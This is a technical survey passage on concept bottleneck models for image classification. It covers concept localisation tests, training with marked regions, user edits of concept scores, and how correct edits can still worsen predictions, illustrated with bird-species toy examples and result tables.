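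The same paper tries to correct the score without retraining CLIP. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, whose attention heads copy information from patches of the image into a summary. The similarity between image and phrase is therefore a sum of contributions, one for each head, layer and patch, plus a remainder. Its method, CHILI, filters out patches that act as general storage and weights each head by how well its map overlaps with hand-drawn masks of the concepts. The weighted contributions form an "object" score, which replaces the full similarity in the CBM.

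The improvement was modest. The area under the ROC curve for separating images with the part from images of the same class without it rose from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet (0.5 is chance). Class accuracy fell by less than one point. On ImageNet, even the unweighted maps outlined parts with a mean average precision of 88%, although the scores built from the same contributions didn't distinguish images with the part from images without it. Both results are possible because a map can correctly show where a tail is when there is one, while its values still add up to a high score when there is no tail.

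### The head as a proxy

Saralajew and colleagues used their BagNet-33 model, which let them trace each score to the exact patch that produced it instead of estimating a heat map. They counted a hit if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the annotated part, and included only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

| Part that the concept names | Hits, species-level labels | Hits, photograph-level labels |
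|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is the best clue to the species, so with these labels a patch of the head predicts "white belly" as well as the belly does. Labelling each photograph separately weakens this shortcut. Tails and legs remain difficult, probably because they are small and lie at the edge of the bird.

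A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat. The evidence was closer to the correct part 52% of the time with species-level labels and 57% with photograph-level labels, where chance is 50%. Small patches limit how much of the image a score can depend on, but the model still learns from the labels which patch to use.

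The removal test gave a matching result. Using models trained on species-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept names and compared the fall in its score with the effect of blurring other areas. In the patch-based model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than with a random mask but only 0.153 more than with a mask over an unrelated part. Most of the effect came from the head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred. Scores for concepts naming other parts fell by 0.135 when those parts were blurred.

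In the CEM, hiding the named part lowered the displayed probability by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than with a random mask and 0.003 more than with an unrelated one. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores gave a reader little sign of it. When a probability is close to 1, the logit can fall substantially with little change in the probability, and blurring may change some predictions by damaging the image. Saralajew and colleagues therefore don't compare the size of the fall between the two models, but within the CEM, hiding the named part affected the score almost as little as hiding an unrelated part.

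### Training with marked regions

Labels that record only whether a white belly is present may let a model use the head instead. An obvious remedy is to show the model where the belly is, as Yan and colleagues do in EA-CBM, the evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model. EA-CBM needs marked regions only in training and works in four steps.

1. **Evidence maps.** A CLIP backbone divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and describes each location p with a list of features F(p). Concept j has a filter vⱼ and a constant βⱼ, which give the evidence eⱼ(p) = vⱼ·F(p) + βⱼ at each location. The concept score is the average of the 256 values. The map is therefore part of the calculation, and Grad-CAM simply recovers its positive values, leaving out the constant.
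2. **Region matching.** The model averages the features inside the marked belly into one vector r. A loss then makes r more similar to the "white belly" filter than to the filters of other concepts: −log[exp(cos(r, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(r, vₖ)/τ)], where τ sets how sharply the loss separates them.
3. **Grounding.** A second loss pushes the evidence up inside the marked region and down outside it. It averages the two areas separately, so that a tiny eye counts as much as the large area around it.
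4. **Matched perturbations.** The model scores the image again with the belly blurred out, and again with other areas of the same bird blurred out, similar in size where possible. A third loss rewards a large fall for the belly and little change for the others.

The last step uses Δₜ, the change in the score when the target is hidden, and Δ꜀, the change when a control area is hidden. The loss is

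s(m − (Δ꜀ − Δₜ)) + ½ s(m + Δₜ) + ½ |Δ꜀|,

where s(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of "u if positive, otherwise 0", m is a margin of 0.25, and the last term is slightly rounded near zero. Suppose the score for "white belly" is 2.0, falls to 0.5 without the belly and to 1.8 without a piece of wing. The belly then costs 1.3 more than the wing, well beyond the margin, and the loss is small. If both masks lowered the score to 0.5, the first term would grow because there is no difference between them, and the last would grow because the control mask did damage.

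Yan and colleagues trained the model with these losses alongside the usual concept and class losses, then froze the concept part and fitted a new linear label predictor. They compared EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs on six datasets, using a version of CTS that counts a hit if the window touches the marked region or, on CUB, contains the annotated point.

| Dataset | Best other CBM | EA-CBM | EA-CBM, concept labels and regions for 5% of images |
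|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 56.0% | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 59.5% | 89.7% | 80.9% |
| MonuMAI (building facades) | 64.5% | 91.0% | 67.9% |
| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 88.2% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| CUB | 56.2% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The gains of 8.6 to 42.2 points come from the marked regions, not the architecture, since the same model without the three region losses scored only 17.8% on CUB. Most of the rival models were not given marked regions, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of having them. CTS also measures nearly the same thing as the training losses, and its window is large enough that near misses count as correct.

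Five per cent of the training images is only 200 photographs on CUB and 53 on MonuMAI, so marking regions by hand is quite practical. But a model trained with few labels can locate concepts well and still score them poorly. Yan and colleagues also measured mean average precision, which is high when images that contain a concept get higher scores for it than images that don't. With 5% of the labels, it fell from 32.0% to 23.0% on CUB and from 81.5% to 47.2% on MonuMAI.

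Even with all the labels, EA-CBM's precision on CUB was 32.1%, against 31.6% for the best other model, and dropping all three region losses made no real difference to that precision. The labels are the noisy ones for each photograph, which limits any model's result. Still, moving the evidence to the right part hardly made the scores match the image better. With the larger CLIP backbone, EA-CBM had the highest class accuracy of all the models on CUB, at 86.0%, but with a smaller convolutional backbone its accuracy was 54.3%, well below ProtoCBM's 68.9%.

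### Repairs that change only the map

SL-CBM (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds concept maps into the model but doesn't need marked regions. A small convolution produces a map for each concept, and an attention module combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to give the scores. An entropy loss encourages compact maps. Unlike in EA-CBM, a map doesn't fully account for its score, because the score also depends on the summary.

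SL-CBM's results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Selvaraj and colleagues' model on RIVAL-10, which includes outlines of the attributes. A larger share of SL-CBM's highlighted area lay inside the right outline (44.6% against 39.3%), but its overlap with the outline, which also accounts for the parts it missed, was slightly lower (16.2% against 17.1%). SL-CBM used its own maps while the other model relied on Grad-CAM, so the differences may come from the maps rather than the models. In Yan and colleagues' retest on CUB, SL-CBM's CTS was 24.3%, less than half that of the sequential CBM.

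Saliency-loss fine-tuning starts from a trained model and adds a penalty when a concept's heat map is stronger outside the marked region than inside it. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers that are not CBMs. With the map penalty alone, the heat maps came to closely resemble the marked regions, but accuracy dropped severely. The method therefore adds a second loss that penalizes departures from the model's original predictions. A heat map is calculated from the network's internal values, so training can improve the map without making the output depend on the right pixels.

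### Do better maps mean greater dependence on the region?

The most direct answer comes from an ablation in which Yan and colleagues trained EA-CBM with different combinations of its losses. For the removal test, they filled the hidden area with the average colour of the rest of the image, whereas training used blurring. They then measured the drop rate, which is how often hiding the named part lowered the score more than hiding areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. A model that responded equally to both would have a drop rate of about 50%. Each cell of the table gives the CTS first and the drop rate second.

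| Dataset | No region losses | Matching and grounding | Perturbations only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 40% / 57% | 83% / 61% | 44% / 77% | 84% / 78% |
| Pascal-Part | 36% / 78% | 89% / 80% | 39% / 94% | 90% / 94% |
| MonuMAI | 49% / 82% | 92% / 84% | 52% / 95% | 91% / 96% |
| FunnyBirds | 33% / 93% | 100% / 94% | 35% / 97% | 100% / 96% |
| CUB | 18% / 66% | 98% / 67% | 24% / 95% | 98% / 96% |
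| CelebA | 65% / 76% | 100% / 91% | 66% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

On CUB, the two map losses raised CTS by 80 points but the drop rate by less than one point. The perturbation loss alone made the scores respond to the right part but left most of the evidence peaks in the wrong place. Better maps greatly increased dependence on the named part only on CelebA. They probably didn't on CUB because the features at the belly's position already contain information from the rest of the bird, so the model can move its evidence there without using the belly's pixels. The same problem limits every localisation test.

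PGCM, a model that matches segmented image parts to prototypes, fits the same pattern. On CUB its CTS was only 51.7%, but its drop rate was 84%. The version of EA-CBM without the perturbation loss had nearly perfect maps but a much lower drop rate. CTS is therefore weak evidence of whether a score depends on the part it names.

The drop rate is also limited because it counts a tiny fall the same as a large one. With all three losses, the average fall ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations of the concept's scores, depending on the dataset, so in the weakest case the score still depended only slightly on the named part. Training on hidden parts could also teach a model a new shortcut, in which it lowers the "white belly" score whenever something covers the belly but still infers the colour from the head when the belly is visible. Replacing the white belly with a red one, as the *SUB*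 images do for other attributes, would expose this shortcut because the belly would stay visible and only its colour would change.

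## How is a score edited for one image?

A user who finds a wrong concept score can overwrite it and have the model predict the class again, without retraining anything. Researchers call this an intervention. It takes five steps:

1. Inspect the contributions and note which concepts separate the leading class from its closest rival.
2. Choose a score that looks suspect.
3. Check the image for that concept.
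4. Enter a new value for the score.
5. Recompute the class scores. Only the label predictor has to run again.

In the toy example, species B leads species A by 2.2 to 0.7. Suppose the user sees a plainly curved beak in the photograph and raises the curved beak score from 0.2 to 1. Species A now gets 2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 2.3 and species B gets −1 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 1.4, so the prediction changes to A. Any beak score above 0.7 would also have changed the prediction to A.

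The outcome also depends on when the user stops editing. If the belly is plainly white and she raises its score from 0.6 to 1 as well, A drops to 1.9, B rises to 2.4, and the prediction returns to B. Both edits are true of the image, but the first changed prediction was based on scores that were only partly corrected.

Some photographs don't show the part of the bird that a concept describes, so Koh and colleagues replaced a CUB score only if the dataset recorded the concept as visible in that photograph. Entering 0 for a concept that describes a hidden belly would mark the concept as absent when it may be present, which can make the prediction worse.

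### What value to enter

The value to enter depends on what the label predictor takes as input. If it takes probabilities or yes-or-no values, the user enters 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". On the knee x-rays, where each score estimates a radiologist's grade, Koh and colleagues entered the true grade. Correcting the scores for two of the ten findings cut the root-mean-square error of the predicted arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

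Logits are harder to edit because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. For CUB, Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values across the training images for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". They call this choice ad hoc, and it can work poorly for rare concepts. The rarest CUB concepts belong to only ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images, so the 95th percentile lies near the border between birds that have the concept and birds that don't. The value entered for "present" may therefore indicate presence only weakly. When Koh and colleagues fed the joint model's label predictor probabilities instead of logits, corrections helped more, although the model was less accurate before any correction.

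In a CEM, the user edits the displayed probability. Setting it to 1 sends the label predictor only the "present" vector. The model still computes this vector from the image, so it can carry information about the species that the edit doesn't remove.

An edit also has no effect if the vectors representing "present" and "absent" are nearly the same. *Measuring What Matters* describes this problem in ProbCBM, which replaces an edited concept with one of these two learned vectors. Training fits the vectors only to the concept detector, and they end up almost identical. On a synthetic decision-support task about robots, perfectly correcting at most one concept per robot raised an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2% but left ProbCBM's at 87.5%.

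### Adding an offset to similarities

When a model compares concept scores by similarity, no fixed value means "present", so one option is to add to the existing score. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on whole datasets in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model, MM-CBM, scores the concepts for the image and for each class name instead of learning a table of class weights. It then multiplies the two lists concept by concept and adds up the five largest products. It also divides by the overall size of each list, so an image score matters only relative to the image's other scores.

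For each test image, Shi and colleagues raised every concept that their labels marked as present:

new score = old score + sδ.

Here δ is the 90th percentile of the model's positive image scores, and s sets the strength of the edit. Another edit replaces all of an image's scores with its yes-or-no labels.

| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Errors fixed | Right predictions broken | CUB accuracy | Errors fixed | Right predictions broken |
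|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – | 76.46% | – | – |
| Add 0.5δ | 87.06% | 41% | 3% | 83.16% | 61% | 10% |
| Add 1δ | 84.69% | 51% | 8% | 77.22% | 61% | 18% |
| Add 2δ | 77.26% | 53% | 17% | 71.74% | 59% | 24% |
| Replace with 0 or 1 | 49.41% | 46% | 50% | 58.64% | 54% | 40% |

The mildest edit worked best on both datasets. Stronger edits fixed few or no additional errors and made many more correct predictions wrong. A large offset probably outweighs the differences between the original scores, which the model needs to tell similar classes apart. Replacing the scores outright discards those differences and treats every concept that the labels missed as absent.

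These gains are weak evidence of what a user could achieve by correcting one score, because the experiment edits many concepts at once and uses concept labels that a user wouldn't have. The labels may also reveal the image's class. As in VLG-CBM, they come from an object detector that checks only for the concepts listed for the image's true class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images this way, every score they raised belonged to a concept that a language model had associated with the true class.

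Another of their results suggests that this matters a great deal. They took a trained MM-CBM and removed all the concepts that weren't on the true class's list, without using information about which of the remaining concepts the image showed. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.9% to 86.5%, nearly as much as with the best edit. They present this as a diagnosis rather than a method because it requires knowing the class.

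As a control, Shi and colleagues shuffled the concepts so that the labels raised the wrong scores. Accuracy was 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB, so the benefit depends on raising the right concepts. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the class, so this control can't show whether the benefit came from the image's content or from hints about the correct class.

### Choosing which score to check

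Checking scores takes a person's time, and the usual version of CUB has 112 concepts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several criteria for choosing which score to check first. The table below applies these criteria to the original toy photograph, assuming all three concepts are really present. The user should check concepts with higher numbers sooner.

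| Criterion | Calculation for concept i | Curved beak | Red wing | White belly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the score | 1 ÷ (distance of ĉᵢ from 0.5) | 3.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Contribution to the classes | Sum of the sizes of its contributions | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Expected change in the prediction | (1 − ĉᵢ)D₀ + ĉᵢD₁ | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected fall in class uncertainty | H − (1 − ĉᵢ)H₀ − ĉᵢH₁ | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 |
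| Actual error | Distance of ĉᵢ from the true value | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

D₀ and D₁ measure how far the class probabilities would move, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the user set the score to 0 or to 1. H is the current uncertainty about the class, measured as entropy, and H₀ and H₁ are its values after each edit. The user's answer isn't known in advance, so both calculations weight the two possible answers by the model's probability for the concept.

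The contribution criterion ranks the red wing above the beak, even though editing the wing cannot affect the choice between A and B. It adds up contributions to each class and ignores whether they cancel out. The two "expected" criteria avoid this mistake. Only the actual error ranks the beak first, but calculating it requires already knowing the answer. Shin and colleagues include it to show how much room for improvement remains.

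On CUB, checking the most uncertain scores first halved the class error after 12 corrections, whereas choosing at random took 43. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs with concepts labelled by experts, choosing scores by the expected change in the prediction worked best, though its advantage over random choice was smaller. This criterion requires running the label predictor about twice for each concept, which usually costs far less than an expert's time. Choosing by uncertainty is simpler, but it leaves confident mistakes until last, such as a score of 0.01 for a plainly curved beak.

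Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when they could divide it unevenly among images, correcting more concepts in images whose scores were uncertain. Asking one question about several concepts also saves time. Koh and colleagues assumed that a person who looks at a wing will name its colour, which gives the correct values for "red wing", "black wing" and all the other wing colours together. With concepts grouped this way, Shin and colleagues needed to correct 7 of the 28 groups to halve the error when they started with the most uncertain groups, and 11 when they chose groups at random.

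All of these experiments use the dataset's labels to simulate a user's corrections. Because CUB's labels describe the species, each correction is also a clue to the correct class. Correcting every concept reduced the class error to 0% on CUB but left it at about 29% on SkinCon. The comparison between criteria is probably sound, since they are all tested with the same labels, but the CUB results overstate how much a person could improve the predictions by describing what is visible.

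### Letting one correction update other scores

In an ordinary CBM, correcting one score leaves the others unchanged, even if they are now inconsistent with it. This matters most when some concepts follow from others. In *TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, the concepts include measurements and the percentage changes calculated from them. Correcting more than two concepts chosen at random made the model less accurate than correcting none, because the corrected and uncorrected values could contradict each other.

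Stochastic CBMs, or SCBMs, use correlations between concepts to update the remaining scores. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model has missed. If a user says that the bird is mainly yellow, a yellow crown becomes more likely too. The model treats the concept logits of an image as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance matrix Σ for all of them. When the user corrects a set of concepts S, the means of the remaining concepts R become

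μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S),

where η′_S holds the new logits of the corrected concepts. For a single correction, each remaining logit shifts by the shift in the corrected one, multiplied by their covariance and divided by the variance of the corrected one.

This makes the choice of the new logit more important. Suppose the model gives "mainly yellow" a logit of 5, and the 95th percentile is 3. If a user confirms that the bird is yellow, setting the logit to the 95th percentile would lower it, and the formula would lower "yellow crown" too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the new logit to lie on the correct side of the old one and within a 99% confidence region around it. Within those limits, they pick the value that makes the user's answer most likely. For a single concept, this shifts the logit by 2.58 standard deviations. If both logits have a standard deviation of 2 and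 a correlation of 0.75, "yellow crown" rises by 0.75 × 2.58 × 2 ≈ 3.9. A logit of −2 would become 1.9, raising the probability from 12% to 87%.

The shifted logit is used only to update the other concepts. The label predictor receives a 0 or 1 for the corrected concept. On CUB and CIFAR-10, concept and class accuracy rose more with each correction than in an ordinary yes-or-no CBM or a CEM, especially over the first few corrections.

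*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds the same mechanism to an already trained CBM. The method freezes the CBM and trains only a small module that predicts the covariances, which took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original CBM. On CUB, class accuracy averaged over all stages of correction rose from 95.5% to 96.8%. The difference looks small partly because the average includes the later stages, when the user has corrected most of the concepts and every model does well.

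Concept realignment replaces the normal distribution with a small neural network. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the network on simulated sequences of corrections. It takes the current scores, including the user's corrections, and predicts better values for the concepts the user hasn't corrected. The method then restores the user's values in case the network has changed them, and uses the updated scores to choose which concept to check next. Without realignment, a CBM needed about 13 corrections per CUB image to go from 68% to 90% accuracy. In some of the paper's tests, realignment cut the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%.

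Other designs build in relations between concepts. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) learn a graph that passes information between related concept scores. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) arrange concepts in a hierarchy, so that switching off "animal" also switches off "dog".

When a concept set is incomplete, the model may rely on unnamed information that the user can't correct. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) adds unnamed "residual" variables to an SCBM and includes them in the covariance matrix, so that correcting a named concept also updates them. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, class accuracy before any correction was 68.2%, compared with 49.0% for an SCBM without residuals. Correcting all 22 concepts raised it above 90%. A linear classifier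 given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9%, so the residuals supplied useful information that the concepts lacked.

The residuals can also make corrections nearly useless. When Marcou and colleagues raised the number of residual variables from 20 to 500, correcting concepts hardly changed the class accuracy. They restored the effect by adding a training loss that penalises wrong class predictions when all the named concepts are set to their true values. But the residuals are still unnamed, so a user can't check whether a correction has improved them.

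Any automatic update is a guess based on which concepts usually occur together. These patterns are especially rigid in CUB because its concepts are labeled by species. For the altered blue jay with a yellow crown, correcting the crown could lower the scores for blue feathers that are visible in the image. Marcou and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem on AwA2, a dataset of animals, where the concept scores became slightly less accurate overall after the first few corrections and recovered only after more were made. An interface should therefore distinguish scores a person has checked from scores the model has inferred.

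### What an edit leaves unchanged

An edit overwrites the concept predictor's output for one image, but it doesn't repair the predictor. If the beak got a score of 0.2 because the predictor relies on the colour of the head, it will do the same in the next photograph, and the user will have to make the same correction again. The backbone's activations also stay the same, and changing those requires a different kind of edit.

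The label predictor doesn't change either, and it may have learned a different meaning for the score than the user intends. Koh and colleagues point out that in joint and sequential training, the predictor learns from predicted scores, which are distributed differently from the true values a user enters.

Suppose a concept predictor gives curved beaks a score of about 0.5 and straight beaks about 0.2. A label predictor trained on these scores learns how much weight to give a difference of 0.3 when predicting the species. If a user raises a score from 0.2 to 1 to indicate that a beak is curved, the class scores move almost three times as far as they would for a typical curved beak. The label predictor treats the edited score as much stronger evidence than any beak score in its training data, none of which was that high.

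Experiments on training methods fit this explanation. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped most in independently trained models, whose label predictors learn from true concept values. On the x-rays, the independent model did slightly worse than the sequential and joint models before any correction, but better than both after all ten concepts were corrected. Shin and colleagues also found that corrections generally worked best with independent training.

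Another remedy is to include corrections in training, as Marcou and colleagues do with an additional loss. The label predictor then learns from the kinds of values users enter, so its response to "curved beak = 1" should be closer to what they intend. But this training rewards predicting the correct class after the correction, and doesn't require the concept predictor to find the curved beak by itself.

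## When does correcting a score make the prediction worse?

An accurate correction can make a right prediction wrong. Suppose the bird in the toy example belongs to species B and has all three concepts. Correcting only the beak score was accurate, but it changed the prediction from B to A. Correcting the belly score as well changed it back.

The table shows the effect of setting different scores to 1. The probability of B comes from applying the softmax to the two class scores. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss is better.

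| Scores corrected | A | B | Probability of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 2.2 | 82% | 0.20 |
| Beak | 2.3 | 1.4 | 29% | 1.24 |
| Belly | 0.3 | 3.2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Beak and belly | 1.9 | 2.4 | 62% | 0.47 |
| All three | 2.0 | 2.5 | 62% | 0.47 |

Even with every score correct, the model gives the right species a lower probability than it did at the start, because the label predictor treats a curved beak as evidence for species A and this bird, which belongs to species B, has one.

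Real models also lose some right predictions this way, as they did in the experiments of Shi and colleagues.

Some of this damage is unavoidable. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal predictor that always gives the correct probability of each class, given the image and the confirmed concepts. Even for this predictor, a true correction can lower the probability of the true class on a particular image, because the confirmed feature may be unusual for that species. But true corrections can't raise its average loss over all images. They reduce that loss by I(Y; C_S | X), the information that the confirmed concepts C_S add about the class Y once the image X is known, which is never negative. If a trained model's average loss rises after true corrections, the cause is therefore a flaw in the model.

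Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, therefore define intervention harm as a difference between averages. If R_S is the average loss after correcting a set S of concepts, the harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_∅ is the average loss before any correction. They call it endpoint harm if S contains every concept and partial harm if it contains only some. If the toy photograph were the whole dataset, endpoint harm would be 0.27 and the partial harm of correcting only the beak would be 1.04. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few users will check fifty concepts.

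### The dispute over leakage

Leakage, the extra class information that a concept's representation carries, is an obvious possible cause. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that it makes corrections invalid. To predict the effect of correcting a concept to "the beak is curved", a user needs to know what value the internal score takes when a beak is curved. An ordinary CBM has no such value because the score also depends on other things in the image, and overwriting it changes the information it carries about them. The paper's model, MCBM, adds a small network that predicts each score from the true concept value alone, and training penalises the gap between the predicted and actual scores. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", so the user has a definite value to enter.

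*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga) takes the opposite view, because most real concept sets are incomplete and a model with an incomplete set can't classify well without leakage. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. It divides the representation of concept i into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a residual Rᵢ that the correction leaves unchanged. R stands for all the residuals, Ĉ for the full representations, C for the true concepts, and the subscript −i for "all except i".

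- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals hold all the information about the class that the image contains and the named concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The overwritten part adds as much class information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the residuals held a second copy of "curved beak", the overwritten part would add too little, and a user could correct the beak without reaching the copy.

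To encourage both, he adds an endpoint loss to training, which is the class loss computed with every concept score replaced by its true value. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss maximises sufficiency. He only hypothesises that localisation will follow, which he expects because networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works.

His main example has 22 named CUB concepts and 500 unnamed activations. Trained with the endpoint loss, it reached 73.3% accuracy before any correction, against 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. It detected the concepts about as well as the independent CBM and gained more accuracy from corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the independent CBM, compared with 2.0 without the endpoint loss. Two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds had 4.5 of the five in common.

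This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to prevent useful corrections. The matching weights are weaker evidence that the model makes predictions the way the independent CBM does, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that the unnamed activations contribute a lot to the predictions.

### How a true correction can do damage

Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. Their theorem covers any error rate p between 0 and ½ and any positive number n. For each such pair, they construct a model with these properties:

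- its concept score is wrong with probability p;
- localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p);
- correcting the score raises the average squared error by at least np.

Because h(p) approaches zero as p does, and n has no upper limit, the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the conditions hold almost perfectly.

The construction has one named concept C and one hidden factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model has to predict Y = C + bU, where b = √(n + 1). Its residual Z is 1 if U differs from the predicted concept Ĉ and 0 if they match. The label predictor therefore needs both Ĉ and Z to work out U, and then it computes Ĉ + bU.

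Suppose b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1. The concept predictor wrongly outputs 0. This matches U, so the residual is 0, which means "same". The label predictor infers that U is 0 and outputs 0, for a squared error of 1. The user then corrects the concept to 1, but unknowingly changes the inferred value of U as well, because the residual still means "same". The label predictor now infers that U is 1 and outputs 11, for a squared error of 100.

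The result is less severe than the word "arbitrary" suggests. The share of wrong answers is p both before and after the correction, so the errors become larger but not more frequent. They grow because a larger b also widens the range of the answers. Relative to the variance of Y, (1 + b²)/4, the squared error always rises by less than 4p, and p must be small for sufficiency to nearly hold. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that his conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because whether a correction is useful also depends on the label predictor.

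Correcting a concept score can make the prediction worse because a label predictor can learn to interpret the residual in combination with the predicted concept, including its mistakes. The correction then changes the concept but not the residual. The proof assumes that the residual stays fixed. Marcou and colleagues' model also updates its residuals, so it could in principle learn to flip Z along with the concept, although the direction of the flip depends on U.

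### A penalty on every harmful step

The endpoint loss only concerns the state in which every score is correct. Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic penalty for the steps in between. During training, they pick a random set S of already corrected concepts and one more concept i, and penalise

max(0, ℓ(S with i) − ℓ(S)),

where ℓ is the class loss on a training image. In the toy example, correcting the beak first costs 1.04. Correcting the belly first costs nothing, but the beak then costs 0.42. The penalty can change the label predictor and the residual. The researchers block it from changing the concept scores, since the model might otherwise reduce the penalty by making those scores less accurate.

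They tested the penalty on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts, chosen to differ in how much class information they leave out. For each model, they simulated corrections in 512 random orders. The endpoint loss alone lowered average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting every concept now helped on average. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a state with a higher average loss than before any correction. Adding the monotonic penalty reduced this share to 51.4% and the average worst partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Class accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was greater for concept sets that left out more class information, as expected from the mechanism.

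The 91.2% counts any rise in average loss above 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the typical probability of the right species by about 0.5% of its value, so most of these partial corrections made predictions only very slightly worse on average.

### Less harm without better corrections

A month later, Lai and colleagues pointed out that harm can fall without any improvement in the corrected predictions. A model that ignored every correction would have no harm at all. Harm also depends on the starting point, so a model with worse initial predictions has less to lose. They therefore split the change in loss, Δℓ, into two averages:

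harm H = average of max(0, Δℓ)

useful gain G = average of max(0, −Δℓ)

The loss after correction is then the starting loss + H − G. Unlike harm as Verghese and colleagues define it, H counts every image whose prediction gets worse, even if the average improves.

They repeated the CUB experiment with 80 newly generated concept sets and got nearly the same reductions in harm. They also measured the loss, which Verghese and colleagues had not reported. In all 80 sets, the monotonic penalty raised the loss before any correction, after some corrections and after all of them. The penalised models' loss was 0.0111 higher than the others' before correction and 0.0069 higher at the worst points along the correction orders, so their harm, the rise between the two, was 0.0042 lower. When the researchers adjusted each model's overall confidence, the gap after correction became too small to detect, but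 the penalised models still started with a higher loss.

Lai and colleagues also tested whether the penalty merely makes a model respond less to corrections. They took the models trained with only the endpoint loss and scaled each correction's effect on the class scores by one constant, typically about 0.13. These rescaled models matched the penalised ones on worst partial harm and had a lower loss before, during and after correction. The penalised models kept one advantage, as average loss rose at some point in 45% of their correction orders, against 61% for the rescaled models.

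In another version, they froze the starting predictions and trained only the response to corrections. For single-concept corrections, the penalty reduced harm to 8.5% of its original level, but it also reduced the useful gain to 9.3%. After they rescaled both responses to have equal harm on the validation images, average harm, gain and loss on the test images differed by less than 0.00004 in the main comparison. The two responses still pointed in quite different directions, so the models may treat individual images differently even though the averages nearly match.

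Lai and colleagues suggest, but have not established, why the penalty also removes useful gain. Even an ideal predictor, which updates perfectly, makes worse predictions for some images after a correction, and the penalty applies to each of these cases. In the penalised models, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps at which the average loss fell.

They found a similar trade-off in breast ultrasound. Their models predict whether a lesion is malignant from six features, such as its shape and margin, and specialists' annotations stand in for a radiologist's corrections. They compared training to minimise the average loss over an image's possible simulated corrections with training to minimise the worst loss. They trained on each of the seven combinations of three image collections and tested on all three collections, which gave 21 comparisons. To isolate the response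 to corrections, they gave both models the average-loss model's starting predictions.

Worst-case training lowered harm in all 21 comparisons, but it lowered useful gain by more, so the loss after correction was higher every time. These are the results for models trained and tested on the same collection:

| Collection | Fall in harm | Fall in useful gain | Rise in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
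| Private250 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

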